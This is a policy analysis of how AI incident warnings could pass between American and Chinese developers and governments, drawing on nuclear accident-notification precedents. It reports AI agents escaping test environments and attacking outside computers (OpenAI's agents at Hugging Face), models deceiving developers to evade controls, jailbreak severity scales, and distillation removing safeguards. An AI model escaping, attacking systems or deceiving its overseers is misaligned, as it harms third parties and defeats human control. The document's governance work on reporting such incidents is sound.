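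Two months later, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, discussed distillation openly in written evidence to a House of Representatives subcommittee. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) argues that a distilled model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. If its developer then releases the weights, criminals can use those abilities freely. Meserole said that efforts to secure American infrastructure would fail unless they also dealt with distillation.

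This makes the Forum an awkward partner for the Chinese companies concerned, which American agencies formally accused in September. If Moonshot told the Forum that one of its agents had misbehaved in training, the report might contain clues about where the training data came from, and its readers would work for companies looking for such clues. The Forum limits how recipients may use shared information. Its May 2026 issue brief lists the permitted uses, which include improving tests, strengthening safeguards and detecting attackers. But members regard distillation as a security threat, so those limits might not stop them from using Moonshot's report against the company.

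Admitting a Chinese company to the Forum would also be difficult, because the company could learn how American developers spot distillation and adjust its methods to avoid detection.

Meserole's argument is also a reason to warn Chinese developers. If distilled models lack the safeguards of the originals, the companies that train them need safety findings more than most. The Forum could assign different staff to safety warnings and to copying, and promise in writing not to use a safety report as evidence of copying, but Chinese companies would have to trust it to keep that promise.

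### Possible counterparts in China

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is the closest Chinese equivalent to the Forum. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a prominent industry consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. By June 2025, 17 Chinese companies had signed its safety commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments are a domestic version of promises that developers made at an international summit in Seoul.

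However, a company's promise about its own conduct doesn't establish whom it should warn. Before sending the alliance a confidential finding, an American company would want to know whether the alliance has a safety contact at each developer, who else reads its messages and how much it tells the ministry. The last question matters because product vulnerabilities must be reported to that ministry within two days.

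CnAISDA is better known abroad. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes and Chinese experts began to want one too. Over the following year, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the role. CnAISDA was formed as a network, which let the government avoid choosing between them. It includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the test institute CAICT.

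CnAISDA launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues conclude that it mainly exists to represent China in international discussions, and they saw few signs that it would test models or do other domestic work. It appeared to have no budget or dedicated staff, while its British counterpart started with £50 million a year and now has more than 100 people. Its website was only in English, and its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. In mid-2025, getting an urgent message to CnAISDA would have depended on a professor answering the phone, though it could have gained staff since then.

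The association's experts do have influence. They include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in Paris and said it had government support, though she didn't say from which part of the government. These people could help negotiate an agreement on sharing warnings, even if they couldn't run the system day to day.

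The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI cannot speak for Chinese companies, but both could explain a finding to engineers who might ignore it if it came from a trade association. They have written a risk-management framework for developers of advanced AI, and the laboratory also tests models. Concordia has access to at least one American developer. In October 2026 its staff visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical employees, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

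| Body | Who belongs | Ties to the state | What it does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American companies | Independent; its members also brief US agencies | Shares confidential findings among members |
| AIIA | Chinese AI companies | Guided by the industry ministry | Coordinates companies and publishes their safety commitments |
| CnAISDA | Universities and research institutes | Has government support; exact relationship unclear | Represents China abroad |
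| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Not membership bodies | The laboratory is government-backed; Concordia is a research group | Research, testing and briefings |

### The companies that signed in Seoul

Some Chinese developers have made safety promises directly to an international audience. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies pledged to write safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would oblige them to act. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. 01.AI and MiniMax signed around the Paris summit nine months later.

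Z.ai has since released GLM-5.2 without cyber or safeguard results, and SemiAnalysis, whose count also covered MiniMax, found few safety results from Chinese developers. These gaps suggest that signing an international pledge does little to make findings available abroad. They don't prove that either company broke its pledge, because a company can follow a safety framework without publishing its results.

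The Seoul list is also a poor guide to whom an American company could contact. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the domestic commitments instead. Z.ai, the first Chinese company to sign the international pledge, is on the Entity List, which makes it one of the hardest for an American developer to write to privately.

### Admitting Chinese companies to the Forum

The simplest design would be for the Frontier Model Forum to admit Chinese members. Several would probably qualify on technical ability. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. Leading Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, so a typical one would pass. The safety requirement would be harder to meet. The 2024 criteria in the Forum's *Membership* also include a record of commitment to safety, and most Chinese developers have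 published little evidence of one.

The legal obstacle is that members share information because they don't want to publish it, so the American exemption for published material wouldn't help. Z.ai would need a licence to receive any unpublished technology. Meserole has told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow them to share, even within the industry as it stands.

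Chinese law would hinder warnings in the other direction. Its vulnerability rules would bar an Alibaba engineer who found an undisclosed flaw in Anthropic's software from telling the Forum's other five members. The Forum has cautioned that companies will hold back if talking to their peers can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, and the American members would know that China's two-day rule imposes such a duty.

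Distillation is the main commercial obstacle. There are also political obstacles. American members would have to explain to Congress why they were sharing secrets with companies they had accused of stealing from them, and Chinese officials might dislike the arrangement too. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that when the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked in November 2026 about an American supply-chain accord with nine partners, she objected to closed and exclusive groupings in AI. A Forum with Chinese members would be less exclusive, but Chinese companies would still be joining a body run by their American rivals.

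Full membership therefore looks unlikely for now, but the Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers. It could include one unlisted Chinese company in that trial, on a single subject, without deciding on membership.

### A separate joint track

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., January 2025), from the University of Oxford's AI governance programme, proposes a less ambitious design. It recommends that international industry consortia include Chinese companies in their existing discussions or set up separate ones with them. It particularly suggests discussing content provenance, meaning ways to show where an image, video or text came from and whether AI made it. It also proposes talks on technical standards for reliability and for tests that deliberately attack a model.

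Content provenance is a sensible place to begin because companies can discuss it without revealing how they train their models. China has required conspicuous labels on synthetic content since its deepfake rules took effect, so its companies already have practical experience with labeling. The exemption for standards work would probably let American companies include even Z.ai in these discussions. Private warnings about faults in real products still face a legal obstacle because the exemption doesn't cover them.

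Companies' lack of interest is a bigger obstacle than their fear of leaks. A common label for AI-generated video might help both countries' companies, but neither group needs it urgently, so they may send policy staff to talks who have little contact with the people who train models. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories had a similar problem when they could discuss only safeguards for materials.

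Provenance labels also have a political drawback, because a label that shows who made a video can expose dissidents as well as fraudsters. American companies that helped design such a label with Chinese partners could face accusations of assisting censorship.

The Oxford researchers chose subjects where they saw common ground and excluded those that seemed too sensitive. This method is good at finding subjects for talks that won't collapse, but it will tend to miss the most useful warnings, since a result about cyberattacks or escaped agents is sensitive almost by definition. They also made their proposal before the worst of the dispute over distillation. A joint track would be more useful if it moved quickly from provenance to an agreed definition of an incident and a standard form for reporting one, which other channels could then use.

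### A link between secretariats

The third design would leave both associations as they are and connect their secretariats. An American developer would send a finding to the Forum, whose staff would check that it belonged to an agreed category and remove anything that identified the company or described its methods. They would then send it to the Chinese secretariat, which would forward it to a named person at each Chinese developer. Warnings from China would follow the same route in reverse.

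Exchanging warnings through a secretariat on each side would require far fewer relationships than direct contact between companies. Direct contact would require 6 × 17 = 102 relationships, one between each of the Forum's six members and each of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese commitments. With two secretariats, each company would need only a domestic contact with its own secretariat, 23 in total, and the secretariats would need one international contact with each other.

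The categories would have to be narrow at first. Agents that escape from a test environment would be a good choice, because a two-sentence warning is enough to act on and needn't mention an unrepaired flaw. Jailbreaks would be harder, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. The secretariats could exchange a severity rating instead of the prompt. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale that the Forum has published for this. The scale rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four questions: how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A three for ability means the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. A Chinese developer that received such a score would know the problem was serious, but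 not where to look for the flaw. The scale covers only cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments on it until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

Export rules are the legal obstacle, because they would apply to the Forum's staff as they do to a developer. The staff may need a licence to send the Chinese secretariat an unpublished message if they know the secretariat will forward it to Z.ai.

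The commercial obstacle is that warnings would be hard to keep anonymous. The Forum has only six members, and even fewer run large experiments with agents, so a Chinese reader could often guess which company had lost control of its system. A developer worried about its reputation or share price might stay silent.

The political obstacle depends on which body runs the Chinese side of the exchange. The alliance includes the companies, but American politicians could describe a message to it as a report on American weaknesses to a Chinese ministry. CnAISDA would be easier to defend as a partner, though it would need staff. Another member of CnAISDA, the China Center for Information Industry Development, already supports industry associations and coordinates more than 20 organisations, but it also works for the military industry, which would worry American lawyers. It might be reasonable for CnAISDA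 to negotiate the terms and for the alliance to deliver the messages. Both governments would probably want a say, since they are trying to set up their own emergency channel.

The American side could also change, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a separate standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would write rules for how developers report safety incidents, though the founders haven't settled who may join. The new body would start without the Forum's record on distillation, but its founders are the three companies that have been sharing the evidence.

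The link between secretariats is the best of the three designs for urgent warnings, because neither side has to admit the other to its private discussions. The two secretariats could test it with little effort before anyone had confidential information to send. Each could pass on a harmless message marked as a drill and count how many companies on the other side replied within a day.

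## US and Soviet agreements on notifying nuclear accidents

An AI accident serious enough to alarm the other country's government would probably call for an official message as well as any from industry bodies. The closest precedents are several agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union joined between 1963 and 1988 to notify each other when a dangerous event had happened or might be happening.

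| Year | Agreement | What a government has to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Nothing; it only provides a channel |
| 1971 | Accident Measures Agreement | Nuclear incidents that could start a war, unidentified objects on warning systems, some missile launches |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Dangerous actions at sea, including missile launches |
| 1986 | Early-notification convention, open to all countries | Nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across a border |
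| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Nothing new; the centres transmit notices due under other agreements |
| 1988 | Launch notification agreement | Every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile |

The hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and was the first such link between two nuclear powers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022). It let the leaders reach each other quickly but did not require them to say anything. The 1972 agreement had a narrower purpose. According to a speech published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, both countries recognised that an unexpected incident between their heavily armed ships could start a world war.

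### The 1971 agreement

The Accident Measures Agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the two governments were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that both delegations were worried about accidental war. They set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. The governments signed an agreement on each subject on 30 September 1971. Six articles of the Accident Measures Agreement contain its main provisions:

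- **Article 1:** Each country maintains its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons and improves them "as it deems necessary".
- **Article 2:** Each country notifies the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
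- **Article 3:** Each country notifies the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications, and this could create a risk of war between the two.
- **Article 4:** Each country gives advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.
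- **Article 5:** In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each country tries to act in a way that the other won't misinterpret. It may send information or ask for it.
- **Article 6:** Urgent messages go mainly by the hotline. Others can go by any route, including diplomats.

Article 2 sets strict conditions for notice. A warhead that might explode near the West German border would probably meet them, but a fire at a Soviet missile base that couldn't set off a warhead would not, even if it killed hundreds of people. The weapon's owner judges whether the conditions apply, and nobody checks that judgement. But because the article covers unexplained incidents, a government can't delay notice by saying it doesn't yet know what happened.

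Under Article 3, a country that detects something alarming has to report it to the other, whichever country caused it. If Soviet radar picked up an unknown object, the Soviets would tell the Americans, who could reply that they had launched nothing. The disadvantage for the Soviets is that they would also reveal what their radar can detect.

The agreement doesn't oblige either country to explain the cause of an incident, even after an investigation. It doesn't specify what facts a notice must contain, and it provides for no inspections and no penalty for silence. A country that receives a worrying message may ask for more information, but the sender doesn't have to answer. The recipient doesn't promise to keep the message private or not to exploit it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the channel for AI incidents that the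 United States and China agreed to in September 2026 also has no means of verification or enforcement.

The number of accident notices either government has sent under Article 2 is not public. Even if neither had sent any, it would be hard to tell whether no accident had met the conditions or the governments had kept quiet about the ones that did. The routine messages the two countries exchanged and a few well-known accidents provide better evidence.

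### How a notice is sent

In 1983 a working group started by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to nuclear incidents. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a broad plan in which the centres would also help to manage crises, keep in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism and discuss each country's nuclear doctrine.

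The two governments settled for much less. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) states that the centres have no crisis-management role and do not replace the hotline or ordinary diplomacy. The original list of notices to be sent through the centres covered only the missile launch notices required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements. It did not include accident notices under Article 2, so the hotline remained the main route for those. However, either government could send other messages through the centres as a sign of goodwill.

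Under the technical rules, the governments would agree in advance on the content and layout of each type of notice. The centres had fax machines of the same make and model, connected by two satellite circuits, one Soviet and one international. Before sending a fax, the operators could coordinate by typing to each other over the same link, and a printer recorded what they typed. The Americans sent messages in English and the Soviets sent them in Russian, leaving translation to the recipient. The machines encrypted each message with random data from floppy disks, and each country delivered its key material through its embassy. Everything the governments sent was confidential unless they agreed otherwise.

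The launch agreement of May 1988 shows that a country can give useful notice while revealing little. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) requires a country to send the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The notice stays valid for four days from the planned date, so a short delay needs no further message. For a submarine launch, the country need only name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, which hardly helps anyone find the submarine. The country also chooses how large an impact area to declare. It need not give the purpose of the test or explain a failure afterwards.

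These notices gave the centres regular work. According to a page from the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988, or about seven a day from the centres' opening on 1 April. In 1997 the American centre handled 15,000 notifications, about 41 a day, although by then it was linked directly or indirectly to more than 100 countries. With a message every 35 minutes on average, staff would soon notice a serious equipment failure, which could go undetected for years if governments used the system only for accidents.

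People at both ends also need to know what to do with a message. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American centre's desk day and night, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. The department's *NRRC Watch Center* says that they follow manuals, which support staff keep up to date, and use software to help with translation. In 2020 the centre worked in six languages, none of them Chinese. Representatives of the American and Soviet centres had to meet at least once a year to discuss how the system was working. Two Russian officers later visited the Washington centre, and American officers were due to go to Moscow the next month, according to Johnson (2004), *U.S., Russian Nuclear Risk Watch Officers Begin Exchange Program*.

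The centre proved useful in a crisis, though its founders had not intended it for that. On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut normal military communications with Russia just as American forces were going on higher alert. Time reports that the State Department's centre sent the Russian defence ministry a message explaining that the alert was "not directed at Russia". By then, staff had been sending routine notices over the link for 13 years. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) lists international cyber incidents among the subjects the centre now handles, which is closer to what an AI desk would do.

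A government may still be unwilling to use a working hotline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) describes political as well as technical failures in the use of hotlines.

### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station detected the fallout, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only that evening. The hotline had existed for 23 years, but the 1971 agreement covered weapons, not power stations, so it did not require the Soviet government to report the explosion. Several countries lost two days in which they could have checked food and milk or warned their citizens.

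Governments then wrote a new rule unusually fast, completing the early-notification convention in four months (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (International Atomic Energy Agency [IAEA], 1986) took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion. It requires a country whose accident could send dangerous radiation across a border to promptly tell the countries at risk and the IAEA, which oversees civilian nuclear power internationally. The country must report the accident's time and place, the likely release of radioactive material, and the cause as far as it is known.

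That duty applies only to countries that have joined the convention, and it excludes nuclear weapons. Many governments objected to the exclusion, so the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, separately pledged to disclose any weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Their pledge depends on harm to other people rather than the risk of war, which was the condition in the 1971 agreement.

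The convention was written just after an accident had shown which facts the neighbouring countries needed. An AI agreement written before a serious accident might require the wrong facts, but one written afterwards would be too late to help the first victims. The two governments could reduce this problem by testing a draft form on past incidents, such as those involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Alibaba's ROME agent.

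### The submarine K-219

The Soviet Union soon had a chance to handle an accident differently. On 3 October 1986, a week after governments adopted the convention, an explosion tore open a missile tube on the submarine K-219, which was near Bermuda with about 30 nuclear warheads aboard. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, sent President Reagan a message about the accident. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) reports that the message arrived two hours before TASS, the official Soviet news agency, announced the accident.

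The message probably came on 4 October, not 3 October as the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes government documents, has it. It came about 24 hours after the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Out Fire on Sub, Tow It Northeast* (1986). Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, mentions the message under 4 October and adds, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect."

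Moscow may not have been legally obliged to send the message. It told the White House that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, and Article 2 applies only when a detonation is possible. The message also went through diplomatic channels, which fits the optional exchanges of information in Articles 5 and 6 better than it fits an urgent accident notice. The case shows that a Soviet leader was willing to report an accident, but it is weak evidence that the 1971 agreement made him do so.

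American officials suggested that Gorbachev was open about the submarine accident because he was meeting Reagan a week later, had been criticised over Chernobyl, and knew the details would come out anyway. American aircraft were already photographing the damage, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, concluded from the photographs that more than the three sailors reported by TASS had died. He seems to have been right, because a fourth man stayed behind to shut down the reactors and couldn't get out. The Americans could also check the Soviet assurance about radiation, and their aircraft found no increase.

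The Soviet submarine K-219 sank on 6 October 1986. The National Security Archive's transcript *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records Gorbachev saying that day that Reagan had thanked him for the information and that the Americans had offered help. He proposed informing the Americans, the IAEA and the Soviet public again, but he worried that the Americans might raise the submarine and learn its secrets. To discourage them, he wanted the message to mention that the Soviet Union was preparing further measures at the site.

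The leaders also softened the bad news. Gorbachev first suggested admitting that radioactive material might eventually leak at great depth. The navy's commander, Vladimir Chernavin, then told the meeting that corrosion would release some radioactivity, but that it would be limited and wouldn't reach the surface. By the end, Gorbachev wanted the message to rule out any nuclear contamination. The recipient of such a notice can probably trust that an accident has happened but should check its reassurances.

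Gorbachev did not know why the submarine had caught fire or sunk, and asked whether it was sabotage. The cause was still in dispute 11 years later. Kudrik (1997) describes two theories, a defect in the missile tube or a collision, and the US Navy has denied that there was a collision. If the rules had required an explanation before the first notice, Reagan might never have received the notice. This supports leaving the cause out of an urgent message, but not leaving it out for good, because other submarine crews could have used the answer.

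The Soviet Union was not always this open. In June 1989, Norway complained that Moscow had not told it about a fire on a nuclear submarine off the Norwegian coast. When smoke appeared near another submarine soon afterwards, the Soviets said it was an exercise. Norway's foreign minister replied that a message would have been useful either way and summoned the Soviet ambassador to protest, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fire Aboard Sub?*.

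Norway and Russia later had a notification agreement but still disagreed about what it covered. In December 2011, a fire burned for 20 hours on a Russian nuclear submarine in a shipyard near Murmansk. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, Norway thought Russia should have notified it of the fire, but the news reached the media first. The two governments then discussed improving the agreement. An agreement that required notice of any fire lasting more than an hour on a nuclear submarine would have left less room for argument.

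### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached Russia's early-warning radar crews, who saw an unidentified object that could have been a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable equipment for ordering a strike, for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea, and experts disagree about how close Russia came to launching a strike by mistake.

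Norway's notice reached Russia but not the radar crews, so a faster line between the governments wouldn't have helped. Norway needed either a direct contact at the radar command or a promise from the Russian government to pass the message on. The notice went to Russian diplomats because the 1988 launch agreement covered only American and Russian ballistic missiles. Officers at Russia's risk reduction centre, which is in the defence ministry, would have been more likely to see why the radar crews needed to know.

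A message from Moscow might also have helped. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement calls for one when an unidentified object could create a risk of war, though it is unclear whether Moscow sent one. A missile fired from a nearby submarine could have reached Russia in minutes, leaving very little time for a reply.

### Designing an AI notice

Governments could avoid some of the arguments Norway had with Moscow by basing the duty to report on something people can observe. The OpenAI staff who saw the first signs of the agents' escape in May 2026 didn't realise how serious it was, so they probably wouldn't have reported it if the duty covered only incidents that might threaten national security. A duty to report any agent that gains unauthorised access to the internet would have applied at once. It would also produce many notices about harmless escapes, but the nuclear centres handled dozens of routine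 messages a day.

A short AI notice could follow the 1988 model:

| Launch notice of 1988 | Possible AI notice |
|---|---|
| Planned launch date | When the agents escaped |
| General launch area | Type of system, without the model's name |
| Impact area | Kinds of outside computers at risk |
| Valid for four days | Time of the next update |
| No explanation of the test | No cause required in the first message |

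Notice of an AI incident would have to come sooner. A 24-hour delay did little harm with K-219, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about three days, so a notice sent a day late would have arrived after about a third of the attack was over. The governments could require a first notice within a few hours and allow weeks for an explanation.

The Norwegian rocket incident is a reason to name the final recipients of a warning in advance. For AI, these would include security staff at DeepSeek, Alibaba or OpenAI as well as an official in each capital. Confidentiality makes this harder, because the nuclear centres could keep messages within the two governments, while an AI warning may be useless unless companies see it. The sender could write one version for officials and a shorter one that the officials must forward to developers. Drills like those suggested for the industry secretariats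 would test whether the shorter version reaches developers.

Developers would also need some protection from blame. Reagan's thanks gave Gorbachev a reason to report again, and he cited them when he proposed the second message. That is only one case, and both leaders wanted their summit to go well. Still, Chinese developers accused of copying models would need a promise that their safety reports won't be used as evidence against them, like the one suggested for the Frontier Model Forum. The governments could make that promise and still investigate the incident by other means. They could withhold the protection from companies that hid an incident, since Moscow's silence caused much of the anger over Chernobyl and the submarine fires.

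The nuclear cases are a poor guide to what would happen when only the developer knows about a problem. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, and American aircraft could photograph K-219. Moscow had little to gain from silence once the other country knew or soon would. An alarming test result inside a company leaves nothing similar for outsiders to detect. Even when AI agents attack someone else's computers, the victim may not know where the agents came from, and Hugging Face did not know for several days after it was attacked.

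Because AI is privately owned, a government can send a notice only after a company has reported to it. A treaty between the two governments would therefore need matching domestic rules on what developers must report and how quickly. Such a system would work best for AI agents that have left a company's network, because outsiders might discover them anyway.

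## The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December there was no public sign that it was working. The two governments don't seem to have published rules on what to report or named the people who would receive the warnings.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both governments called the meeting constructive. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the talks modest.

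The delegations were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese group included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. A Project Syndicate commentary adds that the American officials raised only their concerns about Chinese misuse of AI.

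In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached so far. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed, and Asia Society mainly blames how the channel was staffed.

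Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that they had agreed to government talks on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. He expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

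The first session took place about four months later, during trade talks from 20 to 23 September. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Each government then published its own account of what the two presidents had agreed in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

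| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it valued and respected the American wording, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. The difference is probably harmless while both governments mean the same technology. It could cause trouble in a detailed agreement, because an official could try to avoid reporting a fault in a fairly simple system by arguing that the system wasn't super intelligence.

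On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports him saying that the two countries were still establishing the warning channel.

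Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither remark concerned the incident channel.

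It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Late that month, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two governments had set it for the 27th and had been settling the agenda and participants. There seems to be no public account of a meeting on that date.

### What the agreement leaves open

Neither September statement defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear how serious an incident would have to be, or what each government would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash would count as an incident.

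Experts have suggested very different triggers. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would apply even if the agent had not yet done any damage.

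The Chinese side seems to want firm rules. On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. It proposes that the governments first agree on what counts as a serious risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one government fails to report. It says these details were left until November because time was short in September.

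Washington may resist a binding duty to report to Beijing. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and such a duty could easily look like that.

The governments have not publicly said who would run the channel either. Bessent and He are economic officials, so the delegations match better than in Geneva, but neither man could interpret an agent's logs. Putting AI under the trade talks also ties it to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could stop with them, at a time when the two governments would most need a way to explain an accident.

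### What companies must report at home

Triolo thinks each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

China already has part of such a system in its one-hour and four-hour deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents. Its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But the deadlines apply only to damaging incidents, so they would probably not cover a model that deceived its developer in a test.

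American developers have longer to report incidents, and some of their duties come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A report to California would still have to reach federal officials before it could go to Beijing.

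The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to stop models from unexpectedly entering other computer systems. The reported terms include no deadline for telling the government if a model does enter one.

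Beijing would therefore probably hear about a damaging break-in by a Chinese company's agent within hours, while Washington might hear about a similar break-in by an American company's agent only if the company chose to report it. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that his state could try arrangements first. California has a reporting law but no diplomats to deliver an official notice.

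### The IAPS design

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They published a provisional design for an incident channel after the Beijing summit in May. Its main features are:

- **Civilian hosts.** The State Department would lead on the American side, with CAISI providing technical expertise. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead.
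- **Voluntary notices.** Neither government would have an enforceable duty to send one.
- **Technical facts only.** Officials would use the channel to describe what happened. They would not use it to decide who was to blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.
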